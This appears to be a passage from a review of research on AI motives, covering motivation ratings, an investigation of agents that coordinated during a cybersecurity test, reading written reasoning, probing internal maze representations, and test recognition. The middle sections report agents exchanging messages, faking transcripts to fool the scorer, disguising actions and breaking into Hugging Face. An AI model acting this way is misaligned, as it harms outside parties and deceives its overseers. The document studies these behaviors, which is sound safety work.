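The ratings also predicted behavior. When a model consistently chose one of two tasks, it had rated that task about 12 points higher on average. Ratings correlated at .33 to .41 with how well the model did the tasks, as judged by another model, so they accounted for roughly 11% to 17% of the variation in performance. Telling a model that a task was futile lowered its ratings and its performance. Promising it $1,000 raised its ratings but didn't reliably improve its work.

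Nahum and colleagues conclude that the models behave as if they have motivation, but make no claim about an inner state. This behavior may depend heavily on how people write about tasks. The models reported high motivation to volunteer at an animal shelter, which none of them could do. People in a separate survey expected that humans would be keen to volunteer there but AI systems would not. A model that has learned from human writing that some tasks are dull and others exciting could give ratings that match its choices, even if the ratings don't describe anything that motivates it. The ratings can still help predict which tasks a model will do badly.

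### Why OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to use one specified weakness to break into practice software and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. About 1,200 agents that should have been working separately found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them then took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

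Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, judged that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's scorer worked so that they could fool it, although the more obvious guess is that they wanted to steal the answers. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files.

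The strongest evidence is that the agents already had the answers. Within hours of starting to exchange messages, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any of their tasks. Many were also confident that their own task could not be solved in the required way, so they had little use for anyone else's solution. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets are impossible to break into as intended.

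The agents held back these flags because they thought the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way, but OpenAI hadn't set up such a check. An observer who saw only their actions and assumed their beliefs were correct would have had trouble explaining why they broke into another company when they could already have submitted the flags for full marks.

The agents' earlier and later behavior fits the same explanation. Before the break-in, they worked together mostly on ways to fool the scorer or make their results look legitimate, and that work led them to search for material at Hugging Face. One leading coordinator hoped to find a link between Hugging Face's systems and the test. It seemed to lose interest when other agents found none, though its transcript ends soon afterwards.

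The investigators think agents also joined because they were inclined to help their peers. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information that could help only the others, and one agent, in the investigators' paraphrase of its reasoning, called this altruistic. Another agent, which had suggested an experiment of this kind, abandoned its own version shortly before submitting its work because the risk to its score was too high. So the agents may not all have had the same motive.

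Agents also gave one another assignments, which some may have treated as instructions. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that training had taught agents to collaborate in certain cases, but they didn't examine whether this explained the break-in. A reader of one investigator's personal post, first published on Planned Obsolescence, suggested that the agents may simply have been trying very hard to complete the task, and that communicating and influencing the scorer were useful ways to do it.

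Wanting to understand the scorer is also only a means to a further goal. An agent might want to know how it is scored because it wants reward, because it wants to stay in use for some later purpose, or because training left it with a drive to finish tasks no matter what. Telling these motives apart would require testing the agents in new situations, such as one in which finishing the task no longer earned a good score. The investigators couldn't run such tests because OpenAI had restricted access to the research model behind about 95% of the agents.

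### How far to trust written reasoning

The investigators' conclusion depends heavily on what the agents wrote while they worked. There is good reason to believe much of it, because the agents wrote openly about faking their transcripts to fool the scorer, which an agent trying to look good wouldn't do. Like the donor who admits to giving out of embarrassment, they admitted something that few would admit if it were false.

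The agents seem to have been so open in their reasoning because they didn't expect the scorer to look at it. The investigators aren't sure why, but one possibility they mention is that OpenAI tries not to train models on their written reasoning, so the agents may never have learned to disguise it.

The record has other weaknesses. About 7% of the transcripts contained actions that agents had disguised, though the investigators found only small tests of this. The three investigators also couldn't read all the material, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents they were investigating. It often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and once failed to make clear that an agent's behavior was malicious and deceptive. The investigators didn't catch it lying, but they aren't confident they would have noticed if it had.

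Smith and colleagues accept that a model is usually being deceptive if its reasoning clearly states an intention to deceive. Finding no such statement is much weaker evidence that the model is honest, because written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced the answer. They expect this to become a bigger problem if models learn to do more reasoning without writing it down, write it in code, or stop using ordinary language for it.

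### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also look for beliefs and plans in a model's internal activity. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model, a map of a small maze and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. They trained a separate program, called a probe, to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity. The probe identified roughly 70% to 75% of the squares correctly.

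A wrong move could mean that the model isn't really pursuing the goal, or that it is wrong about where the goal or the walls are. Behavior alone doesn't settle which, but the probe helps. On average, 57.9% of the model's wrong moves would have been right in the maze as the probe reconstructed it. So many of the errors seem to come from an inaccurate representation of the maze rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

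However, some wrong moves would fit an inaccurate map by chance. Across all moves, the reconstructed map explained the model's choices slightly worse than the real maze did. Arghal and colleagues think this is partly because they reduced each blurred location to a single square. When they altered the model's internal activity, its moves changed only if they altered all of its layers at once. The probe may therefore have been reading information that the model wasn't using in that form.

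The researchers used the probe to find what the model believed about the maze, and they had already told the model its goal. Finding an unknown goal would be harder. The behavioral tests gave one hint of a motive nobody had assigned. When the maze contained a useless key, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that text about games had taught the model that keys are worth having.

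### When a model recognizes the test

Tests of motive work only if the system behaves as it would outside the test. Suppose an agent with good motives abuses a tempting opportunity 1% of the time. A schemer abuses it 60% of the time if it thinks the opportunity is real, but only 1% of the time if it recognizes a test. If the schemer never recognizes tests, ten clean results in a row reduce the odds that the agent is a schemer by a factor of more than 8,000. If it has an independent 90% chance of recognizing each test, the same ten results reduce the odds by a factor of less than 2.

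Models can recognize tests. Smith and colleagues showed several Google models prompts from MASK, the honesty test that includes the secret service agent, and asked whether they were likely to see such prompts in real use. The larger, newer models mostly rated them less plausible than prompts from real users. Because the yes-or-no question may have made the models suspicious, the researchers also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro what job a prompt's author probably had. It very often guessed AI researcher or engineer.

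Järviniemi and colleagues instead looked for cases in which models mentioned, unprompted, that they were being tested. Among the models whose reasoning they could consistently read, the Claude 4.5 models did so most often. Features concerning goal conflicts, human review and whether misbehaving would work each changed the odds of such a remark by at most a factor of two. This makes the experiments harder to interpret. If a model behaves better when people will review its actions, it may care about being caught, or the mention of a review may have made it suspect a test. A model may also suspect a test without writing that down, so counting remarks can miss some cases.

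Developers can make the problem worse by retraining a model every time it fails a test. "The Behavioral Selection Model" warns that this may teach the AI to behave well in tests, or to recognize them, without changing its motives elsewhere, and suggests that this happened to some extent with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. If a model treats the secret service agent's dilemma as fiction, it may lie to the president because the story calls for a lie. Knowing about a test doesn't always make a system behave well, either. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, a real company, did so in large part because they knew a scorer would judge them.
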